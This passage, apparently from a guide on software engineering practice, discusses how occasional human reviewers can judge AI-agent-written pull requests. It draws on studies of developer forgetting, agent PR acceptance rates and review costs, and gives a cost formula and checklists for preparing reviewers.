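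Developers' scores on questions about code were not significantly related to how long ago they had last edited it. This seems to contradict the forgetting curve, but 11 of the 17 systems had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and eight had only one active developer. People also remember a system they built better than one explained to them. The study supports teaching a reviewer the overview once and leaving details until a change needs them, but it doesn't show that an occasional reviewer will remember the overview for a year.

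Developers seem to forget procedures faster than subject matter. Kang and Hahn (2009), in *Learning and Forgetting Curves in Software Development*, analysed 556 projects at a Korean software company. They compared each project's labour cost with how long ago its members had last used the same methods or technology or worked on the same kind of application. Knowledge of methods was the easiest to forget. But by "methods" they mean general ways of designing software and running a project, and they compared whole teams across different projects. Their study is therefore indirect evidence that a reviewer will forget one team's rules for approving a change.

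### Coming back after a break

Direct evidence on returning developers is scarce. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) proposed an experiment in which two groups would see the same code at different intervals, because surveys measure only how much people think they have forgotten. In *Breaks and Code Quality* (2023), Amoroso d'Aragona, Pascarella and colleagues planned to test whether developers write worse code after longer breaks. Both papers are study plans and report no results.

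The second plan identifies a problem that also matters for reviewers. A developer who makes a mistake after a break may have forgotten something, or a colleague may have changed the code in the meantime. Notes from the last visit can remind a reviewer of what they have forgotten, but the reviewer can learn what is new only from a list of changes or a colleague.

Breaks are common even among people central to a project. In *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021), the median break among core open-source developers lasted 22 days when they stopped writing code and 41 days when they became inactive altogether. With a memory strength of 65 days, the forgetting curve predicts that they would retain about 71 per cent of their familiarity with a file after the shorter break and 53 per cent after the longer one. An occasional reviewer who comes once a month would retain about 63 per cent. These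 percentages are no more reliable than the 65-day figure used to calculate them.

An occasional reviewer can miss hundreds of changes in a month. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, counted merged pull requests in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source systems for running large language models. From January 2025 to June 2026, vLLM merged an average of 797 a month and SGLang 743, and about 40 per cent of each month's authors were new. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each title would need more than four hours to get through one project's list for a month. Few projects merge changes this quickly, but even at a tenth of that rate, a reviewer needs somebody to pick out the changes that matter.

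### What happens to agents' pull requests

Projects accept most agent-written pull requests in some samples and barely half in others. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8 per cent of agent-written pull requests, compared with 91.0 per cent of human ones. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 54.9 per cent of the merged agent pull requests went in without further changes. Together, these figures mean that projects merged about 46 per cent of all the agents' pull requests unchanged.

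A study by Abujadallah and colleagues, summarised in *VeeReview* (2026), found a much higher rejection rate of 46.41 per cent. That study covered only fixes and used a different, very large collection of pull requests, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Neither is a good forecast for a particular project, because the mix of agents and tasks varies so much.

Published figures on time mostly measure how long a pull request stays open. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found a median time to merge of 1.23 hours for agents' pull requests and 1.04 hours for human ones, which was not a significant difference. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than human ones in every month it covered. They were also merged without any review more often, though this was becoming less common. A quick merge may therefore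 mean that the change was easy to review or that nobody reviewed it. Teams should be more careful about which changes they send to an occasional reviewer when nobody else will read them.

Time to merge also does not measure repeated work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

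### Why reviewers reject them

Many pull requests are rejected for reasons that have little to do with detailed knowledge of the project. In one study that Farrag reviews, most of the rejected pull requests had been abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other work, or failed to build or pass the tests. An occasional reviewer can spot a failed test as easily as a maintainer can, and can find most duplicates with a search.

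Other research suggests a larger role for project knowledge. Abujadallah and colleagues sorted 306 unmerged fixes by 14 reasons in four groups. One group was relevance, which roughly means whether the project needed the change. Farrag, summarising what appears to be the research behind *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, also reports that most rejections with a stated reason reflected the project's context. These studies can classify only the reasons people record, and in another study most rejected pull requests had no comments on the code.

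Missing information may matter as much as faulty code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, 78 per cent of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They use the term "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer takes on when a change arrives without a reason, enough evidence that it works, or somebody who will answer for it later. Even a correct change can have this problem. If an agent shortens the time customers stay logged in from 60 minutes to 15, a reviewer can't approve the change without knowing whether anybody wanted customers to log in more often.

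Most respondents (77.8 per cent) said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects. The researchers recruited partly from projects where agents were known to be active, so the figure may be too high for software teams in general.

### Is knowing the change enough?

One view is that a reviewer needs to understand only what the change touches. The best support comes from Farrag's analysis of 92,042 comments that people left on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories. A program checked each comment, and only 6.5 per cent named a function, file or other item that already existed outside the change. In one of these, the reviewer told an agent that had changed a single file to use a function from another.

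The program missed some references and counted others wrongly. Adjusting for the error rates in Farrag's own checks raises the share of comments that name something outside the change to about 9 per cent. The share was moderately higher in larger repositories. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high in a repository with ten times as many code files, enough to raise a share of 6.5 per cent to 8.6 per cent. Most of the increase was between small and medium-sized repositories.

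Reviewers classed as insiders in the study named outside code no more often than other reviewers did. Perhaps outsiders can find much of it by searching.

The opposing view is that a reviewer must judge a change's effect on the whole system, which people learn last. Zhou and Mockus found that developers' tasks were still becoming more central after three years. Thongtanunam and colleagues, cited by Farrag, found that modules had more defects after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. Farrag also reviews work that found that some design flaws spread to other parts of a system, so a change can be correct where it is made and still do harm elsewhere.

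The 6.5 per cent is also weaker evidence for the first view than it seems. It covers only what reviewers wrote, and a reviewer who doesn't know that another component depends on a function can't mention that dependency. The program looked only for names of items in the repository, so it would miss a comment such as "Don't change this total, the tax office requires it", which depends on the kind of knowledge that takes longest to acquire. Comments also differ in importance. One that prevents every customer's payment from failing can justify having a reviewer, even if nine others only correct variable names.

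Each view is right about some changes, depending on how far the effects of a mistake could spread, whether a test would catch it, and how easily the team could undo it.

| Knowing the change is usually enough | The reviewer needs to know the system |
|---|---|
| Correcting documentation or the wording on a screen | Changing a data format that other programs read |
| Adding a test for behaviour that the team has already agreed on | Changing who may see or do what |
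| Fixing a bug in one component, with a test that failed before and passes now | Changing time limits, retries or the order in which things happen |
| Building an internal report that a few colleagues use | Deleting code that seems to have no use |
| Renaming something that only one file uses | Adding a component that other teams will build on |

To decide whether an occasional reviewer can judge a change, it helps to ask the person who sends out the changes where a mistake would first show up. This is a better test than the size of the change, since one line can change a payment server's timeout. An occasional reviewer can probably judge the change if a mistake would first show up in the changed file or a specific test. A maintainer should read it too if the mistake would first show up in another team's system or at the end of the quarter, or if nobody knows where it would.

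A team should use the first view to choose which changes to send to an occasional reviewer, and the second to limit what it concludes from the reviewer's approval. A team that sends every change to the same occasional reviewer is relying on the first view even for changes where that view is wrong.

### A formula for the hours

The groups can be turned into a plan with a simple formula:

**Hours per review = A/N + B/k + C**

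- A is the number of hours the reviewer spends on what they learn once.
- N is the number of reviews they will do before they leave.
- B is the refresher cost, the hours needed at each visit to recover what they have forgotten and learn what has changed.
- k is the number of reviews per visit.
- C is the number of hours spent reading and judging one change, including whatever they have to learn for it.

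As an invented example, suppose A is 16 hours, N is 40, B is 1.5 hours and C is 0.5 hours. If the reviewer judges one change per visit, each review takes 16/40 + 1.5/1 + 0.5 = 2.4 hours, and more than 60 per cent of that goes to the refresher. With six changes per visit, each review takes 16/40 + 1.5/6 + 0.5 = 1.15 hours. Over 40 reviews, the total falls from 96 hours to 46.

The totals also depend on how long the reviewer stays. If the reviewer leaves after ten reviews instead of 40, one-off learning adds 1.6 hours per review instead of 0.4, and the totals rise to 3.6 and 2.35 hours.

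These figures assume that B stays the same. That is reasonable if the reviewer comes once a month and the team has six suitable changes ready each time. It is less reasonable if only one suitable change arrives each month and the team saves up six, because the reviewer then stays away for half a year. The table shows how the saving changes in that case. B is 1.5 hours after one month in every row.

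| How the refresher cost grows | B after six months | Hours per review, six per visit |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't grow | 1.5 hours | 1.15 |
| It follows the forgetting curve, with a memory strength of 65 days | 3.8 hours | 1.53 |
| It is half an hour plus one hour for each month away | 6.5 hours | 1.98 |
| It grows in proportion to the absence | 9 hours | 2.4 |

In the last row, saving up changes gains nothing, since six months' news takes six times as long to absorb as one month's. Forgetting, however, slows over time, and after a few months the reviewer has already forgotten most of what they will forget. Saving up changes therefore works best in a stable project, where forgetting accounts for most of the refresher, and worst in one that changes quickly. The changes also have to wait, and an agent's work may no longer fit the code after six months.

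For most teams, giving the reviewer more of the suitable changes in one area makes more sense than making the visits rarer. This raises k without lengthening the absence, and the reviewer sees the same files more often.

Extra rounds of review can take more time than they seem to. If 11.8 per cent more rounds meant 11.8 per cent more reading time, C would rise by less than four minutes. But if the agent's revision arrives after the reviewer has gone, somebody has to bring them back, and they may need part of the refresher again. The team can avoid this by having the agent revise its work while the reviewer is still there.

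A reviewer can estimate B by timing how long they need on each of the first few visits before they are ready to judge any changes. C is the remaining time divided by the number of changes. Separate estimates of C for routine and risky changes are useful because a change that affects other components may take several times as long to check.

The formula doesn't measure the quality of the reviewer's judgement, so a reviewer who skips the refresher will look very efficient at 0.9 hours per review. A team should therefore track the share of known faults the reviewer finds as well as the hours. It should also compare the hours with the time a maintainer would need for the same change. If that is half an hour, an occasional reviewer who takes 1.15 hours uses more than twice as much time, which is worthwhile only if the maintainer has something more valuable to do.

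### Preparing the reviewer

This checklist is a judgement based on the evidence above. Somebody who knows the project should be responsible for it, because the reviewer can't tell what is missing from it.

Before the first visit:

- Choose one area of the product, and write down which kinds of change in it must go to a maintainer.
- Teach the rules the product must follow, each with a worked example, and show how the main components fit together. A code tour can help with this.
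- Have the reviewer explain one common operation back, from the customer's action to the stored result.
- Arrange access and a running copy of the product.
- Give the reviewer three old changes with known faults, and go through the ones they miss.

Before each later visit:

- Write no more than ten lines about what has changed in the area, including decisions, people and any document that is now wrong.
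- Have the reviewer reread their own notes from the last visit and check for changes in the agent's standing instructions.
- Collect the waiting changes, and remove any that fail their tests.

With each change:

- Supply the original request and the reason for it, in the words of the person who asked.
- List the other parts of the product that depend on the changed code.
- Attach the agent's record of its steps, with the test results.
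- Name somebody who will answer for the change and can reply the same day.

The reviewer should be free to answer "I can't judge this", and the team should treat that as a useful result. Before leaving, the reviewer should spend ten minutes writing down what they learned and what they were unsure about. Amoroso d'Aragona and colleagues suggest that relearning from scratch may be an inefficient way to remember. Reviewers' own notes are probably the easiest alternative.

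### Signs that the reviewer knew too little

A single review rarely shows whether the reviewer knew enough, since a short approval may be all that a good change needs. After ten or so reviews, patterns are easier to see:

- All the comments concern spelling, names and layout, even on changes to payments or permissions.
- The reasons for approval repeat the agent's account in slightly different words.
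- The reviewer can't name one thing that depends on the changed code or one way the change might fail.
- Risky changes take no longer than routine ones.
- The reviewer never asks a question or passes a change to somebody else.
- The reviewer asks the agent to "correct" something the team built on purpose.
- Maintainers keep undoing or repairing changes that the reviewer approved.

The last sign is the most serious but the slowest to appear, because some faults stay hidden for months. A quicker check is to ask a maintainer to review two of the approved changes again without seeing the reviewer's comments. If the maintainer finds a serious fault, the team should work out what knowledge of the project would have revealed it. If the reviewer relied on an outdated rule, the refresher needs to be improved. If the reviewer didn't know that another component relied on the code, similar changes should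 go to a maintainer, and somebody should recheck those the reviewer has already approved.
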